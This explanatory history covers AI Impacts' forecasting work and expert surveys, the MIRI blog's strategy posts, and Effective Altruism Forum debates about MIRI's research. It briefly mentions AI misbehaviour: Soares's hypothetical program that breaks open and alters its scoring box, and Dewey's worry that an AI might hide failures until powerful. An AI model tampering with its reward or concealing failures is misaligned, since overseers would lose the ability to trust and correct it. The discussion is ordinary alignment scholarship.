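One group of pages estimated what it would cost to rent hardware as powerful as a human brain. Most earlier estimates counted arithmetic operations per second. AI Impacts used traversed edges per second (TEPS), a measure of how fast a computer can follow the connections in a large network. The thinking was that moving information around may limit a brain, or a big computer, more than arithmetic does. The estimate took four steps:

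1. A human brain has about 180 to 320 trillion synapses, the connections between neurons.
2. An average neuron fires somewhere between once every ten seconds and twice a second.
3. If each signal crossing a synapse counts as one traversed edge, the brain manages between 18 trillion and 640 trillion TEPS.
4. A powerful supercomputer provided a billion TEPS for about $0.26 an hour, AI Impacts found, counting only hardware and energy. Matching the brain would therefore cost between about $4,700 and $170,000 an hour.

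AI Impacts guessed that the price of TEPS was falling tenfold every four years. At that rate, the lower figure would reach $100 an hour in about seven years and the higher one in about thirteen.

Each number had its own page, so a neuroscientist who thought neurons fire half as often could halve the result without changing the other numbers. The third step is much harder to defend. The estimate is too low if synapses do more than pass on signals, and too high if much of the signalling is redundant. Published estimates of the brain's arithmetic, which AI Impacts also collected, ran from 10¹² to 10²⁸ operations per second, so the choice of what to count matters far more than the firing rate. Even a perfect comparison would show only when hardware will stop being the obstacle, not when anyone will have the software.

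### Looking for sudden jumps

People will see dangerous abilities coming if AI improves gradually, but they may not if it jumps. Grace said on the podcast AXRP in 2021 that the project on discontinuous progress was meant to find out when technologies had made big jumps, how often this happened and what caused it.

AI Impacts began by offering a bounty for examples. It also offered a smaller bounty for cases of people acting very early against a risk, a subject on which Grace wrote two case studies for MIRI. By November 2015 ten people had sent in many entries, mostly about jumps, and Zolayvar was checking them.

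For *Discontinuous progress in history* (2020), AI Impacts studied 37 trends and found ten events that clearly jumped more than a century ahead on at least one measure. It measured each jump in years of progress at the previous rate, so that it could compare technologies as different as bridges and bombs. For example, if a record had been rising by 2 units a year and a new machine raised it by 300 units at once, the jump would count as 150 years of progress. The first nuclear weapons were worth roughly 7,000 years of earlier progress in explosive power per kilogram.

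So large jumps happen, but the ten events are weak evidence of how often. People submitted examples that already looked like jumps, so the collection is a poor sample of technology in general. The size of a jump also depends on the curve fitted to the earlier data. For warships of the 17th to 19th centuries, AI Impacts found several modest jumps in ship size if it assumed steady or exponential growth, and none if it assumed a growth rate that kept rising. Someone who thinks AI progress is speeding up could explain away a jump in the same way.

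### Asking the researchers

The project's best-known work is a survey of people who publish in machine learning. Müller and Bostrom had earlier given a short questionnaire to four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013, and reported the results in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016). Grace wanted newer answers and less ambiguous questions, and in March 2016 she asked the blog's readers to suggest specific tasks that AI might learn to do.

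For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), Grace, Salvatier and colleagues contacted 1,634 researchers who had published at either of two leading conferences in 2015, and 352 (21%) replied. The survey took about 12 minutes, and each person saw a random selection of the questions, so as few as 24 people judged some of the tasks.

Most respondents answered a question about "high-level machine intelligence", which the survey defined as the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Their combined forecast gave this a 10% chance within 9 years and a 50% chance within 45, or by 2061. A smaller group answered a question about "full automation of labor", the point when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply. Their combined forecast gave this a 50% chance within 122 years.

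A machine that can do every task can presumably do every job, so the two dates should be close together. They are 77 years apart, so quoting either one alone could mislead. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, found a similar gap in 2022 and 2023. They could not explain it but suggested that the order of the questions might matter, since the people asked about jobs had first considered several specific occupations, including one they expected to be among the last automated.

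A subtler change in wording also changed the predicted dates. Half the respondents named the year by which an event would have a given probability, such as 50%, and the other half gave its probability by a given year. The two questions are logically equivalent, but in 2023 the first group's answers put machine intelligence 17 years away and the second group's put it 34 years away. Nobody knows which version produces better forecasts, so Grace and her co-authors average the two.

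The survey's averaged forecasts hide a lot of disagreement. The researchers fitted a smooth curve to each respondent's three answers, then averaged the curves. If one person gives an event a 90% chance by 2050 and another gives it 10%, the combined forecast is 50%, which neither of them believes. In 2016, respondents who had gone to university in Asia expected high-level machine intelligence in 30 years, while those who had gone to university in North America expected it in 74. Averaging also affects the early dates. The median respondent gave full automation a 10% chance within 50 years, but the combined curve reached 10% after 20, at least partly because a few people who expected it much sooner raised the average.

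*How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) examined how much these choices matter. It gave equal weight to the 2023 questions about tasks and occupations, and found that the median expert thought full automation of one or the other was 20% likely by 2048 and 80% likely by 2103. This range is harder to summarise than a single year, but it represents the researchers' answers more fairly.

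### Who answers, and do they know?

Most public argument has been about risk. In the 2016 survey, the median respondent gave a 5% chance that the long-run effect of high-level machine intelligence would be "extremely bad", such as human extinction, and a 20% chance that it would be extremely good. Critics suspected that people worried about AI were more likely to take part.

The 2016 invitation did not mention the survey's topic. Grace and colleagues later compared respondents with a random sample of people who had not replied and described the differences as small, though some were not that small. Respondents averaged 2,741 citations and 8.6 years in the field, against 4,528 citations and 11.1 years for non-respondents, and the share of women among respondents was about half as large. However, neither citations nor seniority predicted when someone expected machine intelligence, so these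 differences probably had little effect on the forecast dates.

In AI Impacts' *FAQ* (2025), Grace answers critics of the 2023 survey, which had a 15% response rate. She thinks this is normal or good for a survey with around 20,000 invitations, and notes that a similar survey of AI researchers got 4%. Of those who answered any questions, 95% reached the end, so few people can have quit because of the questions about extinction. At most about a tenth of respondents said they were particularly interested in the social effects of very advanced AI. Respondents who had given the subject little or no thought put the median chance of human extinction or a similar disaster at 5%, the same as respondents overall.

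People who could hardly remember thinking about the question gave the same answer as the rest. This is good evidence against the suspicion that worried people inflated the result, but it also weakens the case for treating the 5% as expert knowledge.

Respondents might also say 5% when they mean something far smaller. In one experiment by other researchers, people gave extinction probabilities nearly a million times lower after seeing examples of rare events, such as death by lightning. Grace replies that someone who had to round a tiny chance to a whole number would choose 0% or 1%, and that many respondents gave 10% or more. She adds that, to her knowledge, nobody has repeated the experiment. She accepts that "extremely bad" and "severe disempowerment" are vague, and that many respondents may have had something other than extinction in mind.

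It is also unclear whether AI researchers can forecast at all. Grace and colleagues themselves cited a long study in which political experts did worse than crude extrapolation. They hoped that AI might be easier to forecast, since progress in many technologies has been fairly regular over long periods, and that averaging many guesses would help. Grace is more modest in the FAQ, where she says that the forecasts are rough but that every policy on AI already depends on somebody's guess about the future. She also says the survey disproved the common claim that nobody working in AI was worried.

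### The forecasts of 2016 in late 2026

The survey's 32 specific tasks are a better test than the question about machine intelligence, because many of them had forecast dates within a decade. The table shows the year by which each task had a 50% chance of being achieved, according to the combined forecast.

| Task | Forecast in 2016 | By late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series of Poker | 2020 | Achieved around 2019 |
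| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a clothing shop employee | 2022 | Robots fold clothes, but generally more slowly |
| Translate most text as well as a fluent amateur | 2024 | Achieved for widely spoken languages |
| Write a high school history essay that earns high grades | 2026 | Achieved by 2023 |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam, a mathematics contest for students | 2050 | Achieved in 2025 |
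| Routinely find and prove theorems that top journals would publish | 2059 | Proofs achieved; people still often choose the problems |
| Do the whole job of an AI researcher | 2096 to 2140, depending on the respondents' region | Partly achieved |

The respondents predicted progress in language and games quite well, but they were too optimistic about laundry and decades too pessimistic about mathematics. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (DeepSeek, 2025) reports a score of 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, where the best human score was 90. *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (Retraction Watch, 2026) reports that the manuscripts, posted in October 2026, contained solutions or progress on 372 problems. OpenAI had supplied the problems, whereas the 2016 task included coming up with the theorems.

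Experts surveyed more recently were also unsure about mathematics. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes a 2025 survey in which a quarter of the experts gave AI about an 81% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, while another quarter gave it only 30%. In September 2026, OpenAI's agents solved one of these problems, on the equations of fluid flow, as Live Science (2026) reported in *"Why would you ruin your career?"*.

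The forecast for AI research itself looks the worst. Respondents thought their own job would outlast a surgeon's by decades. In *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), 1,171 employees of leading AI companies wrote that those companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. The companies may be wrong about how close they are, but they would have to be wrong by 70 years for the 2016 forecast to be right. The wording of the question may explain some of the error, since people who were asked about occupations gave late dates for nearly everything that required expertise.

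### The later surveys

Grace repeated the survey in 2022, 2023 and 2024 with almost the same questions. For 2023 she and her colleagues invited authors from six publications and conferences instead of two, and paid respondents $50 each.

| Survey | Respondents | 50% chance of machines doing all tasks | 50% chance of machines doing all occupations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2130s |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
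| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

The forecast date for all tasks moved one year earlier between 2016 and 2022, then thirteen years earlier over the next year, during which OpenAI released ChatGPT. The larger pool of respondents does not seem to be the reason, since people from the new venues held similar opinions to the others. Yet the forecasts for 15 of the 18 specific tasks that Grace and colleagues compared with 2016 had moved later. Some of these tasks had proved harder than people expected. Others may already have been done, but the researchers kept every old task on the list and asked when it would become feasible, which encourages respondents to give a future date.

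Opinion about what to do has also shifted. In 2016, 48% of respondents wanted society to give more priority to research on reducing the risks of AI. Sandle (2026) reports in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. That is a much stronger demand, though the two surveys asked different people different questions.

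AI Impacts grew and then shrank. By July 2022 it had received more than $450,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, more than $180,000 from Open Philanthropy and $75,000 from Effective Altruism Funds, according to the EA Forum's *AI Impacts* article. Its wiki listed four full-time staff in October 2023. By November 2026 all four were past contributors, as were Christiano, Salvatier and Zolayvar, and Grace, still based at MIRI, was the only researcher left. In October 2025 she had written on the AI Impacts blog that the results of the 2024 survey were coming soon. By May 2026 the blog had published neither the results nor any other new post.

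## What was the MIRI blog for?

By the summer of 2015, MIRI was posting partial mathematical results on the Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum (IAFF) and new research on AI strategy at AI Impacts. It used its own blog to explain, as an organisation, what it was doing and why to donors, possible recruits and anyone else interested. Staff and guests wrote the posts, and readers argued about the best-known ones mainly on other sites.

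### Announcements and appeals

Many posts were short notices. In spring 2015, MIRI announced two papers on reflective oracles. Luke Muehlhauser, its executive director, then told "friends and supporters" that he was leaving for GiveWell, which evaluates charities. Later that spring, MIRI reported that two of its papers would appear in a conference's proceedings.

Other posts supported MIRI's fundraising. *An Astounding Year*, posted the day before the 2015 summer fundraiser opened, told long-time backers that fewer than five people had worked full-time on alignment a year earlier, and asked how quickly MIRI could now grow. During the fundraiser, MIRI published a series on its strategy and method, including a post for people who could not assess its research themselves but wanted to know whether it was likely to make progress. The fundraiser raised $632,011, more than any previous MIRI fundraiser.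 The posts may have helped, but so did Bostrom's book and the Puerto Rico conference.

### Seventy interviews

Between July 2013 and the end of 2014, MIRI published 70 interviews with outside experts, on subjects from computer chips and biotechnology to progress in philosophy. Muehlhauser wanted to test MIRI's assumptions on people who might disagree, learn things relevant to its strategy, and get to know researchers who might later contribute. Each interview also took only a few hours of staff time, while a short analysis took between 5 and 25 hours and a long one up to 60.

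The interviews were popular by the blog's standards. By February 2014, those with Scott Aaronson and with Hadi Esmaeilzadeh, who discussed the future of computer chips, had each received about 13,500 views, more than any other post except one about when AI would arrive. LessWrong averaged more than 13,500 views a day.

The interviews were weak tests of MIRI's views. Greg Morrisett, who was interviewed about secure software, completely agreed with a MIRI post arguing that mathematical proofs make a system safer but don't guarantee its safety. Other interviews changed MIRI's expectations only slightly. Muehlhauser thought it might take as much work as ten doctoral theses to find evidence that doubled the odds on an important question, which would move someone from 50% to 67%. According to its *2014 Review* (2015), MIRI gave interviews a lower priority from the middle of 2014 because the returns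 seemed to be diminishing.

Muehlhauser heard more pointed criticism from the researchers MIRI hoped to work with. According to MIRI's review of 2013, they most often complained that MIRI's work was not formal enough, or that understanding it would take more effort than they were willing to make.

### Grading its own research

Muehlhauser began the yearly reviews in December 2013. He described the first as qualitative and personal, because MIRI had not found numbers that tracked what it cared about. He estimated that MIRI had published about as much technical research in 2013 as in roughly the previous twelve years combined. A year later he admitted that the research programme had grown less than he had planned, mostly because MIRI had too few staff to start new recruiting efforts.

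The next two reviews were more systematic. In *2015 in Review*, Malo Bourgon (2016) compared progress in each research area with what MIRI had expected. MIRI's *2016 in Review* (2017) graded both years.

| Research area | 2015 prediction | 2015 result | 2016 prediction | 2016 result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical uncertainty and realistic world-models | Modest | Sizable | Sizable | Sizable |
| Decision theory | Modest | Modest | Modest | Modest |
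| Vingean reflection | Modest | Modest | Limited | Modest to strong |
| Error tolerance, including corrigibility | Modest | Limited | Modest | Limited |
| Value specification, including value learning | Limited | Limited | Modest | Weak to modest |

Five of the ten predictions were right. Progress exceeded expectations in two cases, both in the theory of reasoning, and fell short in three, all in work on human error and human values. MIRI had meant to give those last two areas more attention in 2016. Bourgon thought corrigibility might be harder than MIRI had supposed, or that researchers might first need a better account of logical uncertainty.

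MIRI deserves credit for publishing the misses, but its grades are hard to use. MIRI was grading its own work and did not define "modest" or "sizable" in either review. The Open Philanthropy Project, a large funder, reviewed MIRI in 2016 and had reservations about its agenda and technical progress, though it gave MIRI $500,000 that year. MIRI hoped to bring the funder closer to its view in later discussions, but the grades could not help much with that because outsiders had no way to check them.

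### The newsletter as an index

MIRI also sent a monthly newsletter, which the Future of Life Institute republished on its own site. The newsletter was the closest thing to a single list of what had appeared where. The table shows most of the items from the August 2016 issue.

| Item | Where readers could find it |
|---|---|
| *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, a new research agenda | Paper on MIRI's website |
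| *Returns to Scale in Research* | AI Impacts |
| The review of 2015, a report on the summer's events, and advice to the White House | MIRI blog |
| A conference talk on logical uncertainty | Slides |
| Talks by Stuart Russell, Dario Amodei (then at Google Brain) and others | Videos from three events |
| Gwern Branwen on whether computational complexity limits AI; Robin Hanson on brain emulation | The authors' own sites |
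| William Nordhaus on the economics of a singularity; a proof-based argument about containing superintelligence | Academic papers |
| A profile of Nick Bostrom | *Financial Times* |

That month's issue included nothing from IAFF, but other issues did. MIRI listed three new IAFF posts in May 2016 and three more in November, when it also mentioned a question session it had held on the Effective Altruism Forum.

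A subscriber could therefore keep up with much of the work without checking each site. The newsletter was less useful to a newcomer, because it usually gave only the titles of forum posts, such as "Games for Factoring Out Variables", with no explanation of why the results would be useful. The August issue also had nothing from Arbital or Paul Christiano's blog, so someone who relied on it would not have learned about Christiano's disagreement with Yudkowsky.

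### A computer the size of Jupiter

In *MIRI's Approach* (2015), a post in the fundraiser series, Soares explained that MIRI chose its research problems by asking what people would still be unable to solve if the task were far easier. The post is the fullest defence of this method, which a commenter had used in March to justify IAFF's rules.

Soares began with the danger of relying on tests. In 2002 the researchers Bird and Layzell used a simple evolutionary search to design a circuit that would produce a repeating signal. One of the designs used the tracks on the circuit board as a radio receiver and amplified a signal from a nearby computer. If the researchers had tested their designs only on a simulated board without radio, they would not have foreseen this. Soares concluded that developers of a much more powerful search would need to understand how it worked as well as test it.

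He then imagined a programmer with a computer the size of Jupiter. Some tasks become easy, at least in principle. Suppose a box shows pictures, asks questions about them and scores the answers. The programmer could write a program that does the following:

1. Treat every possible program, up to some length, as a guess about how the box works.
2. Discard the guesses that contradict what the box has done so far, and give more weight to the simpler ones that remain.
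3. Use these to predict the score for each possible answer, and give the answer with the highest predicted score.

This would be absurdly slow on a real computer, but it would work if the box were indestructible. Otherwise the program might find that it could score highest by breaking open the box and altering it.

MIRI's technical agenda includes the example of a program that must make as much diamond as possible. This problem is different because no box gives the program a score. The program has to look inside its own predictions for the carbon atoms that make up diamond, but the guesses in the first step predict only what it will observe. More computing power would not help, so Soares thought that some basic idea must be missing.

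He divided the open problems of AI into those that people could solve with unlimited computing power and those that would remain unsolved even then. Most of the field was working on the first kind, and MIRI chose the second. He did not expect anyone to run the resulting algorithms. Mathematicians had run into paradoxes in probability for centuries until Andrey Kolmogorov and others gave the subject firm foundations. AI researchers now use probability theory constantly, although nobody tries to build a perfect probabilistic reasoner.

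### Does unlimited power mislead?

Soares also posted the piece on LessWrong, as So8res, and it drew 60 comments. The main objection came from a user called jacob_cannell, who thought that modern AI was more like computer graphics than like classical computer science. Graphics programmers use many approximations and judge them by trying them out. jacob_cannell added that thinking about unlimited computing power could even hide the right method. Simulating an infinite universe requires an algorithm whose amount of computation depends only on the part being looked at, as in some games, and with such an algorithm the extra power is irrelevant.

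Soares replied that he was not looking for exact solutions, and that a programmer with too much computing power could always leave some of it unused. Kaj Sotala, another commenter, then put the objection better, arguing that even if extra power does not make a problem harder, assuming it may lead researchers to look for solutions in the wrong place. An ideal agent with unlimited power can describe everything using its single best theory of physics, so it matters a great deal if that theory has no carbon atoms in it. A real system would switch between rough and detailed models as needed, and its designers would have to make sure that "carbon" meant the same thing in all of them. Sotala expected AI researchers to solve this problem anyway, because any general AI would need a solution.

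Soares's best argument came from the history of expert systems, which programmers in the 1970s built out of large collections of hand-written rules. Judea Pearl and others then worked out a general way to represent uncertain causes and effects, which replaced many of those rules. Before that, programmers could have said that the world was too messy for anything better. Cannell answered that Pearl's methods had taken over in only a few areas, such as medical diagnosis, and that neural networks finally replaced expert systems nearly everywhere.

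Soares asked how a programmer from the future would explain how a general AI builds its model of the world. He expected a clear explanation of the method, and wondered whether Cannell expected the answer "just a big neural net that I trained for a long time". The developers of the most capable systems of 2026 would mostly have to give the neural net answer, so Cannell had the better idea of how such systems would be built. Soares's original worry about powerful systems whose makers do not understand them still applies.

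### No fire alarm

The blog's best-known essay of the period is *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, which MIRI published on 13 October 2017. In it, Yudkowsky (2017) answered people who thought it was too early for alignment research and proposed waiting until general AI was closer.

Yudkowsky began with a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, who let smoke into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Of eight groups of three students, five did nothing, even when the smoke made them cough. Students reacted 75% of the time when they were alone, but only 10% when they were sitting with two actors who pretended not to care. Yudkowsky thought that people in groups are afraid of looking foolish. Smoke under a door is better evidence of a fire than an alarm, but when an alarm rings, everyone knows that everyone else has heard it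 and that nobody will laugh at them for leaving. Grace (2021) took the thesis to be that no development in AI will make alarm socially acceptable in this way.

He gave five reasons not to wait:

- If people knew that aliens would land in thirty years, they would start preparing at once.
- Inventors themselves misjudge how close they are. In 1901 Wilbur Wright said that powered flight was fifty years away, and he flew two years later. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, and three years later he ran one.
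- Progress depends on the people who know most, so a researcher of average knowledge will see even less warning than Wright or Fermi did.
- Researchers judge the distance by how hard the work feels with today's tools. Yudkowsky estimated that a graduate student could do in a week what the whole field had barely managed with neural networks five years before.
- Confident forecasts often have no model of progress behind them. At a conference where eminent researchers agreed that general AI was far off, he asked for the least impressive thing that they were sure nobody could do within two years. There was a silence, and then two tentative answers.

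He added that any sign would be open to dispute. When a computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, people learned both that AI had improved and that chess was easier for machines than they had thought. He thought the 2016 victory of DeepMind's AlphaGo at Go was better evidence of progress in AI, but nobody could prove it. He advised anyone planning to work on alignment later to spend a couple of hours every six months devising the best scheme they could, and to publish it.

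MIRI's *October 2017 Newsletter* (2017) directed readers to discuss Yudkowsky's essay on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, or on the redesigned LessWrong, then in open beta. A thread also began on MetaFilter, where one reader complained that AI had the opposite problem, since people had been calling it ten years away for longer than the reader had been alive. This is a fair criticism of the second reason, because Wright and Fermi are only two striking cases, and Yudkowsky did not count how often inventors had been right or too hopeful.

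LessWrong's readers mostly accepted the essay's main claim and argued about the details. One compared the situation to rolling a twenty-sided die until it shows a 1. Before every roll, including the last, the expected wait is still twenty rolls, so someone can reason perfectly and still get no warning. Another thought people obey fire alarms mainly because of childhood drills, and suggested choosing a milestone in advance and training people to respond to it. A reader with longer timelines replied that the lack of visible signs of general AI was at least weak evidence that it was not close. Others found the essay repetitive and wanted a summary.

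Yudkowsky was too sure that the obvious signs would come only at the very end. He imagined that when general AI was almost complete, sceptics would still be pointing out that no AI could hold a sensible conversation or write a computer science paper. AI systems have since done both. Worrying about AI has also become respectable without any single event that made it so. The Future of Life Institute reports that by August 2026, more than a thousand employees of AI companies had asked for an option to slow down. Yudkowsky was right that people would see the same signs and still disagree about how much time was left.

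## What did the Effective Altruism Forum add?

The Effective Altruism Forum (EA Forum) was useful mainly because researchers had to defend their programmes there to people deciding where to donate or what career to choose. Anyone could ask why MIRI's research deserved money, and could reply if the answer was poor, whereas MIRI chose which questions to answer on its own blog. The forum produced little new alignment research.

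### An open door

Ryan Carey announced the forum on LessWrong shortly before it opened on 10 September 2014. In *Announcing The Effective Altruism Forum* (Carey, 2014), he wrote that the company Trike Apps had built it from LessWrong's code, with the same karma system, in which users earn points from other users' votes. The forum had no connection to any institution at first.

New users of the EA Forum could comment and vote immediately, whereas a newcomer's comment on the Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum (IAFF) stayed hidden until two members had approved it. Posting on the EA Forum at first required 30 karma. Carey lowered this to 10 after a month, as he wrote in *One month in, it's time for more introductions*. By then users had added 43 posts to about 100 from an older group blog.

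Carey expected few users to want to discuss the technical side of AI or decision theory, and thought those who did would go to LessWrong. One LessWrong reader hoped the new forum would not spend 10% of its conversations on AI risk and only 1% on government policy, and another joked that a proper balance would be 99% on AI.

AI was a small part of the Effective Altruism Forum in its early years. The forum gained 460 posts in 2015, more than three times as many as MIRI's researchers and collaborators wrote on IAFF. Of 21 posts listed in its archive for February 2015 and its pages for August and December, one was about how much good AI safety work does and two were about catastrophic risks in general. Most of the others were about giving, charities and local groups. The sample is small, but it fits what Carey expected. *Effective Altruism Forum web traffic from Google* reports that the site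 was busiest in December and January, when many people choose their yearly donations.

### What would count as success?

On 11 June 2015, less than two weeks after he became MIRI's executive director, Soares spent three hours answering questions on the forum. He answered more than thirty, and the thread grew to 128 comments.

One reader asked how MIRI measured its success. The first serious measure Soares gave was the number of posts on IAFF. He also counted papers, conferences, people who had attended a workshop, and people outside MIRI who had produced a technical result. He said he tracked these because progress on the main problems was a very fuzzy measure. But the other measures reflect activity more than usefulness. For instance, the count of forum posts rises by two when one post makes a conjecture and another refutes it.

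His answer about the next five years was easier to check. He hoped for a version of AIXI, Hutter's ideal agent, that was part of the world it reasoned about, so that people would know in principle how to build an aligned AI if they had unlimited computing power. He named five open problems and said he would be thrilled by serious progress on any of them. When he returned to the forum in 2016, he reminded readers of this list and said logical induction was serious progress on two or perhaps three of the five. He would have lost confidence in MIRI's approach if nothing of that quality had appeared within five years.

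Wei Dai asked how MIRI knew its work was not irrelevant, or even harmful because it might help others build dangerous AI. Soares accepted that a good theory of logical uncertainty would probably bring advanced AI closer. He would still rather have ten years spent building systems on sound theory than twenty years made up of "19 years of hacks and 1 year of patches". This assumes that developers would use the theory if they had it, which later became the main point of dispute about MIRI's research.

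Another reader worried that new effective altruists were going from concern about existential risk to a focus on AI to donating to MIRI with hardly any thought. Soares had not seen this happen. Several donors had asked him who needed money most, and the year before, MIRI had referred some of them to the Future of Humanity Institute.

### How can an outsider judge?

MIRI held a second session, "Ask MIRI Anything" (MIRI, 2016), on 12 October 2016, during its yearly fundraiser. Someone asked how a person with only college-level mathematics should evaluate its work. Rob Bensinger of MIRI knew no shortcut and suggested gathering many pieces of indirect evidence, which left donors relying on experts who disagreed. In MIRI's favour, Stuart Russell's group was interested in several of the same problems, and a leading conference had accepted the work on reflective oracles. Against it, no leading decision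 theorist had publicly endorsed MIRI's decision theory, and advisers to the Open Philanthropy Project, a large funder, doubted that much of MIRI's agenda would make AI safer.

Someone else asked why MIRI was not holding the session on Reddit, where more people would see it. Bensinger replied that effective altruists already shared much of MIRI's knowledge and many of its priorities, so MIRI could take more for granted. The forum's readers were therefore already familiar with the concern about AI, even though they were not specialists in the mathematics.

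Gregory Lewis, a doctor, was harder to satisfy. Under MIRI's fundraising post that month, he pointed out that Open Philanthropy had asked academics to review MIRI's papers and was still unconvinced of their quality. MIRI said this was because even experts needed long conversations to see the value of its work. Lewis replied that Daniel Dewey of Open Philanthropy had worked with MIRI before and had spent over 100 hours trying to understand it. If MIRI could not convince Dewey, it seemed to Lewis "more like a mystical tradition than a research group". He thought it more likely that MIRI was not doing much good research.

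Soares blamed himself for part of the misunderstanding. Dewey had asked which specific failure would occur if developers did not understand logical uncertainty. Soares had tried to answer, but thought he should have said that MIRI did not choose problems that way. When Dewey wrote down his understanding partway through the review, Soares discovered that they had been misunderstanding each other on many points. He told Lewis that scepticism was reasonable for risk-averse donors.

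Lewis had also bet the researcher Carl Shulman $1,000, at even odds, that Open Philanthropy's next review would not be more favourable. Lewis lost and conceded that MIRI was doing better than he had thought. Shulman had the money sent to MIRI. The bet depended on one funder's opinion, so its outcome did not directly show whether the research would make AI safer.

The fundraiser brought in $589,248 from 251 donors, about $160,000 less than its basic target, and later donations made up the difference. Lewis suggested that Open Philanthropy's mixed review had made donors less enthusiastic. It may have, but some donors might have expected Open Philanthropy to pay instead.

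### Comparing the charities

In December 2016 Ben Hoskin published *AI Risk Literature Review and Charity Comparison* on the forum. It was the first in a yearly series of comparisons for donors who had decided to fund work on AI risk but still had to choose an organisation. Hoskin read the organisations' research and considered, among other things, whether AI researchers with no interest in safety would have written the same papers anyway, since a donation that paid for such a paper would have achieved little.

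Hoskin concentrated on published papers and mostly left out blog posts and conferences. This kept the task manageable for one person, but it was a poor way to judge organisations that did much of their thinking on forums and blogs. Most of the decision theory on IAFF never became papers, so it would have counted for very little.

In the next year's comparison, *AI Safety Literature Review and Charity Comparison* (2017), Hoskin wrote that MIRI's agent foundations work required considerable belief in its long-term vision, and that its quality was hard to judge independently. Hoskin also thought MIRI's announced move towards machine learning was a mistake, but found less sign of it in the published research than expected. The comparisons seem to have mattered to MIRI, which cited the first one among the endorsements it showed to donors that winter.

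### Dewey's assessment

Dewey led Open Philanthropy's work on technical AI safety. In July 2017 he posted his own view of MIRI's theoretical work, *My current thoughts on MIRI's "highly reliable agent design" work* (Dewey, 2017). "Highly reliable agent design" refers to MIRI's attempts to describe how an AI should reason and make decisions. It includes decision theory, logical uncertainty and Vingean reflection, but not corrigibility or value learning. MIRI's staff and others had already disputed parts of a draft. Dewey published it without fully revising it, because working on it longer in private would have kept it from everyone outside a small group of colleagues.

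Dewey and his colleagues had spent more than 100 hours trying to write down the case for this research. The detailed versions did not persuade them or seem to capture what MIRI thought, so he used a simpler one:

1. Advanced AI will have a huge effect on the world, and people will be unable to intervene once some systems are capable enough.
2. Developers who have no satisfying account of how an AI should reason will make many mistakes when they design one.
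3. Even minor mistakes in the design are likely to be catastrophic.
4. Developers therefore need such an account first.

He agreed that some mistakes could cause a catastrophe and that existing theories such as AIXI were inadequate. But he thought it fairly likely that MIRI's theory would not describe the advanced systems people actually built. He had found no case of anyone using a complete set of axioms for reasoning to explain or prevent a fault in a real AI system. Two accomplished machine learning researchers had told him that AIXI inspired their work, but MIRI was claiming much more than inspiration. Someone could describe a neural network as an approximation to an ideal reasoner and still learn nothing about how it could fail.

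Another reason Dewey doubted the research was that few AI researchers supported it. He considered whether MIRI's unacademic style had just put them off. He thought this had happened in philosophy, where MIRI's decision theory had few supporters even though he believed it was a significant advance. But AI researchers had taken up other topics from MIRI, such as corrigibility, and Open Philanthropy's reviewers had generally understood the papers they criticised.

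He thought a mature version of the theory had about a 20% chance of significantly helping people build aligned AI if there were little other alignment research. He lowered this to about 10% to allow for other research that might make the theory unnecessary.

Dewey's main hope was to train AI to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of, an idea he took largely from Christiano. A very harmful decision would then have to result from a series of steps that people endorsed. The AI would not need to imitate human judgement perfectly, as long as it recognised unfamiliar situations and asked for help. If a deeper theory proved necessary, Dewey thought failures in earlier systems would probably reveal this, though he accepted that an AI might hide some failures until it was powerful.

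Dewey still wanted someone to fund MIRI's research, since he thought it had a real chance of mattering and few other funders would support it, but he thought MIRI was already about the right size. One commenter objected that if a line of work has a 10% chance of being decisive for human survival, as many people as possible should be doing it. Dewey had partly answered this in the post, saying that funding other safety research would do more to bring AI researchers into the field.

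So far Dewey has been right about how AI systems would be built, since developers did not base the leading models of 2026 on anything like MIRI's theory. His alternative looks less promising than it did, because developers now train agents to get results as well as approval.

### The replies

Soares thought Dewey's summary was decent but objected to the third step. He thought a serious flaw would most likely lead to an AI that did not work, or one that its developers could see was misaligned but did not know how to fix. He worried about early choices that seem small but are hard to reverse. In the early 1970s, the designers of the programming language C chose to mark the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of storing its length, and that choice was still causing security holes decades later.

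Dewey again asked for an example of a failure that the theory would address. Soares named several kinds, including deception, but said that a better understanding of reasoning would help with many of them at once and that few problems matched a single failure. His answer fairly describes basic research, but it gave donors no obvious way to tell whether the research was working.

Kaj Sotala offered an example of how an incomplete theory can be useful. When several programs use the same data at once, they may overwrite each other's changes or wait for each other forever. Programmers developed temporal logic to state requirements such as "a program that asks for access will eventually get it". The logic helps them avoid one kind of fault, though it leaves out other aspects of the system, such as its speed and appearance. MIRI's theory might do the same for part of an AI. Dewey found the comparison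 interesting, and it weakens his argument, because he had looked only for complete descriptions.

Wei Dai thought that Christiano's approach might look better only because fewer people had criticised it. Christiano partly agreed, but replied that his ideas were easier to criticise because he was already writing code for them, and that MIRI would eventually meet many of the same difficulties. Jacob Steinhardt, another of Open Philanthropy's advisers, had followed MIRI since 2011 and still found Christiano's reasoning easier to understand. But he worried that people trained in machine learning might share a blind spot.

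This led Dai to look up who had advised Open Philanthropy on its grant to MIRI. All four advisers, including Christiano and Steinhardt, had a background in machine learning or favoured an approach based on it. Steinhardt couldn't think of anyone outside MIRI who knew its work better than Christiano. Dai replied with a list of people from IAFF, including Abram Demski, Sam Eisenstat and Vladimir Slepnev. The small forum had made a group of informed reviewers visible, but Open Philanthropy had apparently not looked there. Some of these reviewers, though, were close enough to MIRI that it later hired them.

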